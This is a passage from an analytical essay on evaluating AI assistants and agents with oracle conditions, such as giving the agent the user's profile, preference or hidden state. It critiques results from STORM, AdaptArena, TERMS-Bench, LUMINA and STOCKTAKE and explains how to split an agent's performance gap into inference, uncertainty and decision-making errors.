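A written profile may describe what the user usually wants and omit what they want today. In the example of brief and detailed answers, suppose profiles record the right length for 85% of requests. An agent that sees only the profile follows it and scores 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 = 8.8. Another assistant has no profile, but its users mention the length they want without being asked, and 90% of them express it correctly. That assistant scores 9.2 because it has better information about the current request.

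The evaluator can fix this by giving the oracle the conversation as well as the profile. The oracle can then follow the user's statement whenever it conflicts with the profile, and score at least 9.2. But this works only if users keep stating their preferences, and people who know that an assistant has their profile might stop, even on days when the profile is wrong. The oracle would then score 8.8 again, even though the evaluator had withheld nothing from it.

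### Does moderate uncertainty help?

*When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that moderate uncertainty about the user can produce better results than complete information. If so, an oracle condition with a full profile would be a poor upper bound. The paper's framework, STORM, has GPT-4o-mini play users with tasks such as renting a flat or finding a carer. After each turn, the simulated user writes down its private thoughts and rates its satisfaction from 0 to 1. Four language models act as the assistant, with or without the user's profile. The researchers also set 0%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the profile's attributes to "unknown". The data consist of 4,800 dialogues with 600 user profiles.

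Average satisfaction was higher with the profile in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and masking level. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60% masking, which scored 0.92 without the profile and 0.88 with it. Qian and colleagues suggest that the missing information kept Claude from making premature assumptions and led it to explore the user's needs. They also describe assistants that saw an elderly user's age in the profile and assumed the user needed simplified instructions. A language model could plausibly misuse a profile this way, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the exception.

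The main difficulty is that masking changes the user. Qian and colleagues intend the unknown attributes to represent people who don't fully understand their own needs, so a simulated user at 60% masking has vaguer requirements than one at 0%. The effect is visible in the results for assistants without a profile, which saw none of the attributes at any level, so masking couldn't alter what the evaluator told them. Yet between 0% and 80% masking, their average satisfaction rose from 0.75 to 0.80 with GPT-4o-mini, from 0.74 to 0.79 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.70 to 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B. Perhaps people with fewer definite requirements are easier to please. Claude's 0.92 also comes from the condition without a profile, where it had the same access at 60% as at 0%.

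The two conditions also differ in their instructions. The prompt without a profile includes an instruction not to make assumptions about the user's preferences or needs, while the prompt with a profile includes one to take the profile into account and adapt to the user. If Claude made fewer assumptions without the profile, it may have been following instructions.

The figures provide little evidence that moderate uncertainty helps in general. Without the profile, Claude scored 0.78 at 40% and 0.80 at 80%, so its high score at 60% is isolated, and no other model shows a similar peak. Qian and colleagues give no error bars. They report that Claude's replies improved users' clarity about their own needs by 18% at 60% compared with 0%, but their separate clarification score for Claude fell from 5.23 at 0% to 4.66 at 60%.

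A direct test would keep each simulated user's profile complete and mask only the assistant's copy, with the same instructions throughout. If the assistant still did better with less information, this would be evidence that it used the full profile badly. The proof would still hold, because it assumes an oracle that uses the profile well.

### Games in which knowledge lowers the payoff

A lone decision maker can always ignore information, but in a game the other players may react to someone having it. Suppose one player writes "heads" or "tails" on paper and another guesses the word. If the guess is correct, the guesser gets 2 points and the writer loses 1. If it is wrong, the writer gets 2 and the guesser gets nothing. The writer can also decline to play, and then both get 0.

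If the writer chooses at random and the guesser can't see the paper, the guesser is right half the time and averages 1 point. The writer averages 0.5, so the writer plays. If the writer knows that the guesser can see the paper, playing would mean a certain loss of 1 point, so the writer declines and the guesser's payoff falls from 1 to 0. A guesser who could see the paper without the writer's knowledge would earn 2, so the loss comes entirely from the writer's change of behaviour.

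*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses a richer version, in which a player can pay for a chance to learn the opponent's move. In one of its games, cheaper information lowers that player's payoff, because the opponent more often chooses a safe option to avoid exploitation. The player would like to promise to ignore the information but cannot make the promise binding. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games that favour whoever moves first, where seeing the first move leaves the second player worse off. It proves that, under generic conditions, any game can have a negative marginal value of information unless changes to the game are restricted in advance. All the players can lose at once, as in a contest between two teams in *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against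 Teams* (2022).

Communication games are closer to the situation of an assistant and its user. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies a listener who gathers facts before hearing from a better-informed speaker. The extra facts can leave the listener worse off, even in some games with only three states, three actions and two messages. The speaker decides what to reveal based on what the listener already believes, so gathering facts can deprive the listener of a message that would have been more useful than those facts.

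These results don't apply to a test in which the simulated user or counterpart follows a fixed policy and reacts only to what the agent does. They matter when the other side is a person, or a language model whose prompt mentions what the agent knows. They also matter when the evaluator trains the user and the assistant together, because the user can then learn a different strategy for an informed assistant.

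### Tests of a claimed ceiling

Exhaustive search, as in the public-goods game, proves that an oracle achieves the maximum on the score used in the search. Without such a proof, experiments can show that an oracle condition is not an upper bound, but passing a test only makes it more credible that the condition is one.

One way to test whether an agent benefits from the true state is to give it a false one. Shi and colleagues did something similar in a ride-hailing simulator, where the hidden state is the set of rules by which each of eight drivers accepts or rejects trips. A dispatcher with the true rules earned 38.92 points, and one with the beliefs HARP had learned earned 27.61. When the researchers assigned the learned beliefs to the wrong drivers, the score fell to 6.87, below the 11.11 earned by a dispatcher that treated all rules as equally likely. Each average has a standard error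 of about 10 points, but all the dispatchers faced the same saved queues of requests. An evaluator of assistants could similarly swap profiles between users. If the assistant in the oracle condition scores just as well with another user's profile, it isn't benefiting from the true one.

Evaluators can also try to improve the oracle by shortening the profile, stating more plainly what it implies for the task, or using a stronger language model with the same tools. Any reliable increase in the average score shows that the earlier version wasn't the best possible policy. If evaluators instead give the oracle extra attempts, such as five runs, they should give an agent without the state the same number and have a fresh judge score each agent's winning run.

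A stricter test uses the scores of ordinary agents, separated by hidden state. Suppose the evaluator has tested policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$, none of which sees the state. A state oracle could follow whichever of them works best for each kind of user, so

$$\sum_z p(z)\max_i V(\pi_i,z)\;\le\;\sum_z p(z)\,V^*(z).$$

An oracle condition that scores below the left-hand side can't be the state oracle, even if it beats every individual agent. In the brief-or-detailed example, the agent that always answers briefly averages 6.8 and the one that always answers in detail averages 5.2. The first scores 10 with users who want brief answers and the second scores 10 with the rest, so the left-hand side is 10. An oracle condition that scores 8 therefore fails the test, even though it beats both agents' averages. Picking the highest of several noisy averages inflates the left-hand side, so the evaluator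 should choose the best agent for each state on one set of conversations and measure its score on another.

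## What does an oracle condition reveal about where an assistant fails?

An oracle condition changes only what the assistant knows, so ignorance of the added fact can't explain the failures that remain. If the assistant succeeds more often, the fact was useful, but the evaluator still has to find out why the assistant didn't obtain it by itself.

### What a single comparison can rule out

Missing information about the user can hide an assistant's other problems. In one AdaptArena task, a user who saves products in the shopping cart asks the web agent to save an anti-chafing balm. Suppose the agent doesn't know this preference and puts the balm on the wish list. When the evaluator adds a sentence stating the preference, the agent may try to use the cart but keep reloading the product page. This shows that the agent also has trouble operating the website, which wasn't visible when it chose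 the wish list.

A single pair of runs, one with the oracle's fact about the user and one without, is weak evidence because language models' output is usually partly random. If an agent completes a task half the time whether or not it has the fact, it will fail without the fact and succeed with it in a quarter of all pairs, and do the opposite in another quarter. Evaluators should therefore compare averages over many tasks or repeat each task several times.

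Some of the improvement from the added sentence may also come from help with using the website rather than from knowledge of the user. Some of AdaptArena's preferences are close to instructions, such as narrowing the electronics category to video projectors. An agent that reads this learns both what the user wants and which control on the page to use.

### Acquiring, selecting and executing

AdaptArena has 480 tasks for its ten personas. Half of the tasks require one preference and half require two. Shin and colleagues ran six language models on every task with different amounts of information and measured the share of tasks each model completed.

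| Language model | No profile | Past sessions | Full profile | Relevant preference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.71% | 15.62% | 68.33% | 82.92% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.17% | 15.00% | 56.04% | 72.29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.96% | 12.71% | 51.04% | 71.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.92% | 11.67% | 41.87% | 62.92% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 8.96% | 11.04% | 46.46% | 66.87% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.29% | 10.42% | 25.21% | 40.83% |

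An agent given only the past sessions has to infer the user's preference, recognise that the task calls for it, and follow it. An agent given the full profile doesn't have to infer the preference, but still has to recognise that it applies and follow it. An agent given only the relevant preference just has to follow it.

Gemini-3-Pro failed on 17.08% of the tasks even when it was given the relevant preference, so these failures arose in execution. Its success rate fell by 14.59 percentage points when it had to select that preference from the full profile. Acquiring the preference from past sessions was by far its largest problem, lowering the success rate by a further 52.71 points.

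Qwen-3-VL-32B, by contrast, failed on 59.17% of the tasks even when it had the relevant preference, so better knowledge of the user would not have prevented most of its failures. Failures to select the preference accounted for another 15.62 percentage points, and failures to acquire it for 14.79. Qwen-3-VL-32B completed fewer tasks from past sessions than Gemini-3-Pro did, so its lower acquisition figure doesn't mean it is better at acquiring preferences. A user profile adds little to its score because it can't carry out most of the tasks even with the right information.

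The failed runs illustrate the difference between selecting the relevant preferences and carrying out the task. When a user who prefers European cheese asked for blue cheese, one agent with the full profile applied that preference correctly but also sorted the products in the user's usual order, which the task didn't call for, and gave the wrong answer. Another agent looked for a USB mouse and ignored the user's preference for gaming products. Agents with only the relevant preference avoided these mistakes, but some assumed without checking that a "favorite" must be in the wish list or the order history.

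Some execution failures are not the agent's fault. Shin and colleagues found that pages repeatedly failed to load in some runs. Their automatic checker also compares many answers with a reference text, so it could reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The 17.08% is therefore an upper bound on the failures caused by Gemini-3-Pro's own execution in this condition.

The loss from acquiring preferences is also weaker evidence about the six models than it appears in the table, because none of them read the past sessions directly. A separate program, the same for every model, searches the user's sessions for the two that best match the request. It passes screenshots from them to another language model, GPT-5-nano, which writes a short summary of the user's preferences. Only this summary reaches the agent. If Shin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-nano with a better reader, all six scores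 in the "Past sessions" column might rise without any change to the models in the table.

### Was the preference in the past sessions?

An assistant can't infer a preference that the user's behaviour doesn't reveal, so evaluators need to know whether the evidence was sufficient before they blame the assistant for poor inference. Shin and colleagues tested this with two people unconnected to the project. Each looked at 60 past sessions, in random order and with the preferences hidden, and tried to name the preference behind each one. They were right in 85.83% of cases on average, so most of the sessions contained enough evidence.

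The 85.83% figure may overstate the share of tasks a person would complete. The annotators looked at sessions one at a time, whereas an assistant has to find the relevant ones among the twelve in a user's history. Half of the tasks also require two preferences. If a person had an independent 85.83% chance of recovering each, they would recover both about 74% of the time.

Using the right sessions was a bigger problem than finding them. The search program found the relevant session for 71.88% of the tasks, but the agents' behaviour matched the user's preference in only 22.50% to 29.79% of runs, depending on the model. Shin and colleagues obtained these *preference alignment scores* by giving another language model, Gemini-3-Flash, the full record of each run and a description of the preference, and asking whether the two were consistent. Two of the researchers also checked 90 runs by hand.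 Gemini-3-Flash's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.80 and 0.87, and their agreement with each other was 0.93.

The alignment scores differ greatly between kinds of preference. For tasks that depended on a product filter, the search found the relevant session 75% of the time, but the agents' behaviour matched the preference in only 3.3% of runs. The agents often sorted the products instead of filtering them. Most failures therefore came after the search, either when GPT-5-nano interpreted the session or when the agent acted on the summary.

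For the choice between the cart and the wish list, the search found the relevant session only 5% of the time, yet the agents matched the preference in 63.3% of runs. Shin and colleagues interpret the second figure as the success rate once the search has found the session, but the counts don't support this. There are 20 single-preference tasks of this kind, so 5% is one task, or three runs across the three models averaged. A rate of 63.3% is possible with 38 of 60 runs but not with three. Most of the matching agents must therefore have chosen correctly without the relevant session. With only two places to save a product, an agent that guesses will match the user's preference about half the time.

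An alignment score measures an agent's behavior, which is not always evidence of the information it had about the user. To separate the two, an evaluator could also score agents that have no information about the user and compare alignment rates for each kind of preference.

Shin and colleagues ran a similar check on task success rates. They gave agents past sessions from a different user, the one whose preferences most contradicted the actual user's. Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 15.62% to 7.50%, close to the 7.71% it achieved with no profile. GPT-5-mini's fell from 11.67% to 7.71%. The small benefit these two models got from past sessions therefore depended on having the right user's sessions. The evidence is weaker for Qwen-3.5-27B, which completed only ten fewer tasks out of 480, a difference that could easily be chance.

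### Agents that matched the preference and still failed

Another way to look for failures of execution is to use the alignment scores to select only the runs in which the agent's behaviour matched the preference. Gemini-3-Pro had 133 such runs. It completed the task in 63 of them (47.37%) and failed in the other 70. In 31 of the failures it didn't stop at the right time, in 19 it got stuck in a loop, and in 15 an action such as a click didn't work. The remaining five had other causes.

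Shin and colleagues conclude from results like these that inferring the preference correctly is necessary but not sufficient for success. The 70 failures support the claim that it isn't sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is less well supported, because 12 of Gemini-3-Pro's 75 successes came from runs that the judge had marked as not matching the preference. The judge may have been wrong about some of these, or the agent may have reached the right answer by luck.

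The discrepancy between two measures of execution is larger. Gemini-3-Pro succeeded in 47.37% of the runs in which its behaviour matched the preference, but in 82.92% of all runs when its prompt included the preference. If both figures measured how well the model acts on a preference it knows, they should be similar.

The failure rate among matching runs can't replace an oracle condition as a measure of execution. In the oracle condition, Shin and colleagues gave the agent the preference in all 480 tasks. The 133 matching runs were a selected group, which may contain an unusual share of tasks that are hard to finish. Their agents also worked from a summary of two past sessions. In a task that required one preference, at least one of those sessions was irrelevant, and the summary may have included a preference that misled the agent.

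### Splitting a negotiator's gap into three parts

The AdaptArena comparison doesn't distinguish between an assistant that draws poor conclusions from the evidence and one that draws good conclusions but remains uncertain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, try to distinguish the two in TERMS-Bench, the negotiation test in which the hidden state belongs to a counterpart.

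They run each language model in three conditions. In the *base* condition, it has to infer the counterpart's worst acceptable price, urgency and stance from the conversation. In the *oracle-posterior* condition, it receives the exact posterior in every round. In the *revealed-type* condition, it receives the counterpart's true state. Zhang and colleagues then compare the model's average payoffs, $U_{\text{base}}$, $U_{\text{post}}$ and $U_{\text{reveal}}$, with the payoff $U^*$ of a reference policy:

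$$U^*-U_{\text{base}}=\underbrace{(U_{\text{post}}-U_{\text{base}})}_{\text{inference}}+\underbrace{(U_{\text{reveal}}-U_{\text{post}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}+\underbrace{(U^*-U_{\text{reveal}})}_{\text{control}}.$$

The inference term is how much the model improves when a correct belief replaces its own. The uncertainty term is how much further it improves when it is given the truth. The control term is meant to measure how much the model still loses by acting badly on the information it has. Zhang and colleagues find the reference policy by working backwards from the last round, choosing the action with the highest expected payoff for each belief and history of offers.

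The table gives each part as a percentage of the model's total gap to the reference policy. The three parts add up to 100%, so any figure that Zhang and colleagues don't state can be calculated from the other two.

| Language model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |

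GPT-4o-mini's payoff barely changed when it was given the counterpart's true state, so inferring that state more accurately would not have helped it much. In the base condition, it also earned less than a simple program that concedes 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smaller models have trouble acting on the true state, while stronger ones have trouble deciding under uncertainty.

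Other results from the same test also suggest that negotiators can use information poorly. Zhang and colleagues had 13 language models negotiate with two kinds of counterpart. Both kinds followed the same pricing rules, but one wrote messages that gave real clues about its stance, while the other wrote neutral messages. All 13 models earned less from the informative counterparts. The loss was between 0.9% and 6.3% of the range of prices acceptable to both sides, and for nine models it was too large to attribute to chance. An ideal negotiator could have avoided the loss by ignoring the clues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

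Accurate beliefs also did not guarantee high payoffs. Grok 4.20 stated the most accurate beliefs about its counterparts, but its payoffs ranked in the middle.

### What the control term leaves out

The control term is −31% for Claude Opus 4.7 because the agent in the revealed-type condition is given the counterpart's true state, while the reference policy has to infer it, much like the Bayes filter in *STOCKTAKE*. The term therefore reflects this difference in information as well as any bad decisions.

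In the earlier example of brief and detailed answers, the best policy for an assistant that doesn't know the user's preference is to ask and follow the reply, which scores 8.2. Suppose the assistant being tested always answers in detail and scores 5.2. When it receives the correct probabilities, 60% for brief and 40% for detailed, it switches to brief answers and scores 6.8, but it still doesn't ask. When it receives each user's preference, it follows that preference 95% of the time and scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6.

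| Policy | Knows the user's preference? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base assistant | No | 5.2 |
| Assistant with the exact posterior | No | 6.8 |
| Reference policy | No | 8.2 |
| Assistant with the true preference | Yes | 9.6 |
| State oracle | Yes | 10 |

The inference term is 6.8 − 5.2 = 1.6, the uncertainty term is 9.6 − 6.8 = 2.8, and the control term is 8.2 − 9.6 = −1.4. They add up to the gap of 3. Although the control term is negative, the assistant still acts imperfectly, because it ignores the preference of one user in twenty and so loses 0.4 compared with the state oracle.

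If $U_S$ is the state oracle's score, the control term is

$$U^*-U_{\text{reveal}}=(U_S-U_{\text{reveal}})-(U_S-U^*).$$

Here $U_S-U_{\text{reveal}}$ is the loss from acting badly once the true state is known, 0.4 in the example, and $U_S-U^*$ is the value of perfect information, 1.8. The control term therefore understates the loss from bad decisions by the value of perfect information. Grok 4.20's control term of zero could mean that it acts perfectly and knowing the counterpart's state is worthless, or that knowing the state is very valuable and Grok loses all of that value through bad decisions.

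Zhang and colleagues note that a negative control term means the agent did better than their "discretized" reference policy. To keep the calculation manageable, they allow only five levels of urgency and round the counterpart's limit price to steps of 50. This can make the reference policy slightly worse than the best possible one. But an exact calculation could also produce a negative term, as it does in the example.

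The uncertainty term has a related problem. In the example, the assistant with the exact posterior scores 1.4 less than the reference policy, although neither knows the preference. It loses these points because it doesn't ask, which is a bad decision, but in the formula they are part of the uncertainty term. The full relation is

$$U_{\text{reveal}}-U_{\text{post}}=(U_S-U^*)+(U^*-U_{\text{post}})-(U_S-U_{\text{reveal}}),$$

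or 2.8 = 1.8 + 1.4 − 0.4. A large uncertainty term can therefore come from valuable hidden information, from poor decisions under uncertainty, or from both.

Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest that poor decisions matter a great deal. Giving it the exact posterior over the counterpart's state closed only 1% of its gap to the reference policy. The reference policy is also uncertain about that state, so uncertainty alone can't explain the remaining 99%.

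The reference policy has other advantages over the language model. It is given the tone and posture the simulator chose for each message, while the language model has to infer them from the text. It also has the exact rules for how each kind of counterpart responds to offers. In this simulator, conciliatory counterparts are more likely to accept an offer from someone who has held firm. A language model that learns its counterpart is conciliatory might reasonably assume the opposite and make concessions. Zhang and colleagues' formula would count the result as a failure of control, even though the model lacked this fact about the simulator.

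An evaluator can avoid negative terms by comparing policies that have the same information about the hidden state. The difference $U^*-U_{\text{post}}$ measures the utility lost in decisions under uncertainty, and $U_S-U_{\text{reveal}}$ measures the loss in decisions with full knowledge. In the example these are 1.4 and 0.4, and neither can be negative except through sampling error or rounding. These comparisons require a state oracle as well as the reference policy.

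### The order of the steps

Even with well-matched references, the size of each part depends on which problem the evaluator removes first. Suppose an assistant identifies the right preference for 40% of users and carries out a preference successfully half the time. It must do both to complete a task, so it succeeds with 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of users.

If the evaluator first supplies every user's preference, success rises from 20% to 50%, and perfect execution then adds the other 50 points. If the evaluator first makes the execution perfect, success rises only to 40%, and supplying the preferences adds the other 60. Missing information therefore accounts for either 30 or 60 of the 80 points, depending on which problem the evaluator fixes first.

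Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different situations. A developer who can't improve the execution should expect better information about users to add 30 points, while one who has already fixed the execution should expect it to add 60. The average over the two orders, 45 points, is what economists call the Shapley value. It divides the 80 points without favouring either order, but it doesn't predict the result of any actual improvement.

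In AdaptArena, Shin and colleagues could supply the preference but could not give an agent perfect control of a browser, so they measured the preference's effect only with execution errors still present. The same information therefore appears more valuable for agents that execute well. Giving agents the relevant preference instead of past sessions added 67.30 points for Gemini-3-Pro and 30.41 for Qwen-3-VL-32B. If Qwen handled web pages better, its gain would probably rise, even if it inferred preferences no better.

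Zhang and colleagues' formula also has a fixed order, with inference first and control last. If they revealed the counterpart's state first, supplying the correct posterior afterwards would add nothing, and the inference term would be zero for any model that reasons sensibly. They could also improve the decisions first. Their language models state a belief about the counterpart in each round, so the program that computes the reference policy could choose actions from those beliefs. If it earned far more than the language model with the same beliefs, the model's decisions would be at fault, however accurate its inference was.

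### Switching each oracle on and off

To find out whether two problems affect each other, an evaluator needs to remove each of them separately and then both together. Let $J_0$ be the assistant's score without help, $J_A$ and $J_B$ its scores with one kind of help, and $J_{AB}$ its score with both. The *interaction* is

$$I=J_{AB}-J_A-J_B+J_0.$$

An interaction of zero means that each kind of help adds the same amount with or without the other, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. In the example above, the interaction is 100 − 50 − 40 + 20 = 30 points. It is positive because the assistant needs both the preference and the ability to carry it out. The interaction also equals the difference between the 30 points attributed to missing information in one order and the 60 points in the other.

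The interaction is negative when each kind of help makes the other less useful. Suppose an assistant that always answers briefly scores 6.8. Giving it the user's preference raises its score to 10, and advising it to ask about the preference raises its score to 8.2. With both, a sensible assistant doesn't ask and still scores 10. The interaction is 10 − 10 − 8.2 + 6.8 = −1.4, because the advice adds 1.4 points for an assistant without the preference and nothing for one that has it.

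*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of design to test language models on three simple games. Its oracles supply skills rather than facts about a user. In ListWorld, the model deletes items from a list until the list matches a target. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree for a particular value. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes. A program can compute the best next move in each game, so the researchers can give the model accurate help at every step.

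One study switches three kinds of help on and off. *State tracking* describes the current situation, such as which items remain in the list. *Planning* gives the model a small subtask that leads to one of the best available moves. *History pruning* deletes the earlier steps from the prompt. Pruning is possible only with state tracking, because otherwise the model would lose the information it needs to continue. This leaves six combinations instead of eight. These let an evaluator measure the interaction between state tracking and planning, but not between state tracking and pruning.

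The help improved success in most cases, but its effect depended on the model and the game. Among four Qwen3 models, pruning helped the two smaller ones (4 and 8 billion parameters) and harmed the two larger ones (14 and 32 billion). State tracking tended to help the larger models more, while the effect of planning hardly depended on size. State tracking was the most useful kind of help in TreeWorld, where the model has to remember which branches it has explored, but made little difference in GridWorld. Pruning helped most in ListWorld and was harmful in GridWorld.

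An ideal agent would lose nothing from pruning, because the description of the current situation contains everything it needs. So the larger models' losses are another case where an agent given the truth performs worse because the evaluator also removed something. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that knowing where it came from may help a model in GridWorld. They also adjusted the worked examples in the prompt to suit each combination of oracles, since models did worse when the examples had a different format. Each comparison therefore changes the examples as well as the oracles.

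To compare models of different sizes, Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger models longer games so that all the models started with similar success rates, about 30% in ListWorld and TreeWorld and 75% in GridWorld. Otherwise, a strong model would appear to benefit less from help only because it had less room to improve. They then averaged the effect of each kind of help over the other kinds. This average is a fair summary of how useful each kind is, but it hides interactions between them. An evaluator can see those only by comparing the separate combinations.

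Long tasks can produce interactions even when two kinds of help work independently. Rakhsha and colleagues found that models could choose a correct move more than 60% of the time and still almost never finish a long game, because a single mistake can be fatal. Suppose a game requires 20 correct moves in a row. A model that gets 20% of moves wrong finishes about 1% of games. If each of two oracles halves its error rate, either one alone raises this to 12%, but both together raise it to 36%, an interaction of about 13 points. For a better model with a 5% error rate, the same oracles raise success from 36% to 60% separately and to 78% together, an interaction of about −7 points.

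In both cases, each oracle halves the remaining mistakes whether or not the other is present. The sign of the interaction changes only because success requires 20 correct moves in a row. Evaluators who find an interaction in the success rates should therefore also check the mistake rate per step before concluding that two weaknesses are connected.

The same design would work for an assistant like those in AdaptArena. One switch would add the user's preference to the prompt, and the other would replace the browser with a few reliable commands, such as sorting the products or adding an item to the cart. Detecting an interaction between the switches would take more data than comparing two conditions, because an interaction combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. With 480 separate tasks in each condition and a success rate near 50%, a difference of about 6 points between two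 conditions would be hard to attribute to chance, but an interaction would have to reach about 9 points. Using the same tasks in all four conditions, as Shin and colleagues did, would usually lower both thresholds.

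## How well could any assistant do without seeing the state?

No assistant can close all of its gap to the state oracle, because the observations don't reveal enough about the user. To find out how much of the gap a better assistant could close, an evaluator needs to know the score of the best policy limited to the same observations.

### The best attainable score

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected score of the assistant being tested and $U_S$ that of the state oracle, as before. The *best attainable score*, $J^*$, is the highest $J$ of any policy whose actions depend only on the history $h_t$. The gap to the oracle is then

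$$U_S-J(\pi)=\underbrace{(U_S-J^*)}_{\text{out of reach}}+\underbrace{(J^*-J(\pi))}_{\text{recoverable}}.$$

In the brief-or-detailed example, where $U_S$ is 10 and $J^*$ is 8.2, an assistant that always answers in detail has a gap of 4.8. A better assistant could recover 3.0 of that gap, and the remaining 1.8 is the value of perfect information.

Decision theorists call a policy that reaches $J^*$ *Bayes-optimal*. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule after every observation, then picks the action with the highest expected score under that belief, including the benefit of anything the action reveals. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli (2019), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard result that the belief can replace the hidden state, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. In the example, the Bayes-optimal policy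 is to ask and then follow the reply.

The best attainable score, $J^*$, depends on the observations and actions that the test allows. It would be 6.8 if the assistant could not ask questions. Letting the assistant ask questions or read the user's calendar may therefore raise $J^*$.

The Bayes-optimal policy also uses facts about the population, here the 60–40 split and the 90% reliability of replies. An assistant that is new to these users lacks this information, so it can score below $J^*$ even if its reasoning is correct.

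Nobody can compute $J^*$ for open-ended conversation or web browsing, but evaluators can sometimes find upper and lower bounds on it. Any policy that doesn't see the state gives a lower bound, and a strong reference policy with the same information as the assistant gives a useful one.

### A reference that sees the same dashboard

*STOCKTAKE*, by Sagar Deb and Ashwanth Krishnan, compares language models with a reference given the same information. The test has no user, and the hidden state is that of a supply chain. Each model restocks an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Every week it reads a dashboard, places an order and writes down its reasons. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes about three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, so the model saves money if it notices trouble early.

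The six hidden factors are demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each switches between normal and stressed conditions with fixed probabilities, whatever the model does. A random seed determines all 26 weeks in advance, so every policy tested on a seed faces the same events and the same misleading signals.

Because the factors are independent, the reference can keep an exact belief about each one separately. If $b_t(x)$ is the probability that a factor is in condition $x$ in week $t$, $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between conditions, and $Q$ the probability of a dashboard reading $y$ in each condition, the update is

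$$b_{t+1}(x')\propto Q(y_{t+1}\mid x')\sum_x P(x'\mid x)\,b_t(x).$$

Suppose the reference assigns probability 1 to the canal having been on alert last week. From that state, the canal closes with probability 0.5, and a false alarm occurs with probability 0.2. Both make the count of passing ships collapse in exactly the same way for one week. After a collapse, the probability that the canal has closed is therefore 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, and even a perfect reasoner has to wait another week to be sure.

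To choose an action, the reference tests a few options against its sampled futures: ordering nothing, or ordering four or six weeks' demand by either route from any supplier under contract. It tests protective measures only when the relevant risk is high enough, such as locking the freight rate when the probability of rising rates exceeds 30%.

Deb and Krishnan place each model's cost on a scale between this reference and a simple rule that ignores the dashboard's warning signs and always orders up to a fixed level of stock, about 93 units:

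$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{simple}}-C_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A skill of 0 means the assistant did as well as the simple rule, and a skill of 1 means it did as well as the reference. On one seed, the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference spent an average of $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan selected 50 seeds from a pool of 200, leaving out those on which the simple rule and the reference cost nearly the same and favouring those with several problems at once. Each of four models then played every seed once. To measure beliefs, another language model read each model's written reasons and recorded which factors the model described as a current problem. Of the 677 weeks with at least one stressed factor, the "weeks diagnosed" column below gives the share in which the model named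 such a factor, calculated from the weekly counts in the paper.

| Language model | Failures detected | Mean delay (weeks) | Weeks diagnosed | Skill | Seeds cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 74% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 76% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | 80% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | 69% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

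All four models detected most of the hidden failures, usually in the week they began, but two of them spent more on average than a rule that does not use the warning signs.

### Does the shortfall isolate acting from knowing?

The reference has no information that the model lacks, so the gap between them excludes the value of perfect information. Deb and Krishnan argue that a shortfall on this scale therefore comes from acting on beliefs rather than from forming them. But a model can still misread the dashboard, and the skill score alone can't separate poor beliefs from poor decisions. Their argument depends on the detection rates to make that distinction.

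The reference and a model can see the same observations, reason well, and still reach different beliefs, because the reference knows the true probabilities behind the simulation while the model gets only a description in words. The model can learn from the description that a canal closure and a false alarm look identical for one week, but not that closures are more common. If it puts the chance of a closure at 50% after the ship count collapses, it has reasoned sensibly, but it will make different decisions from a reference that puts the chance at 71%.

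The detection rates don't capture such differences, because they record only whether the model named a problem. On the seed where Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.26, it recognised the port congestion in week 16 and cut back its sea orders. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were on their way, most of them held up by the congestion. Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to act on a correct diagnosis. But Claude may also have expected the port to clear sooner. Under the simulation's probabilities, congestion lasts about five weeks on average, and the prompt doesn't mention this.

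False alarms don't count against a model's detection rate either. A model that reported all six problems every week would detect every failure immediately, but it might waste a lot of money on problems that didn't exist. False alarms don't seem to explain Claude Sonnet 5's losses, since about nine in ten of its air shipments coincided with a real disruption on the nine seeds where it did worse than the simple rule. Deb and Krishnan give no comparable figure for Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two models with the fastest detection and the lowest skill.

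Some individual runs are better evidence of poor decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, but then locked its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. It detected the reopening only after committing to these costs, and it finished with a skill of −1.45.

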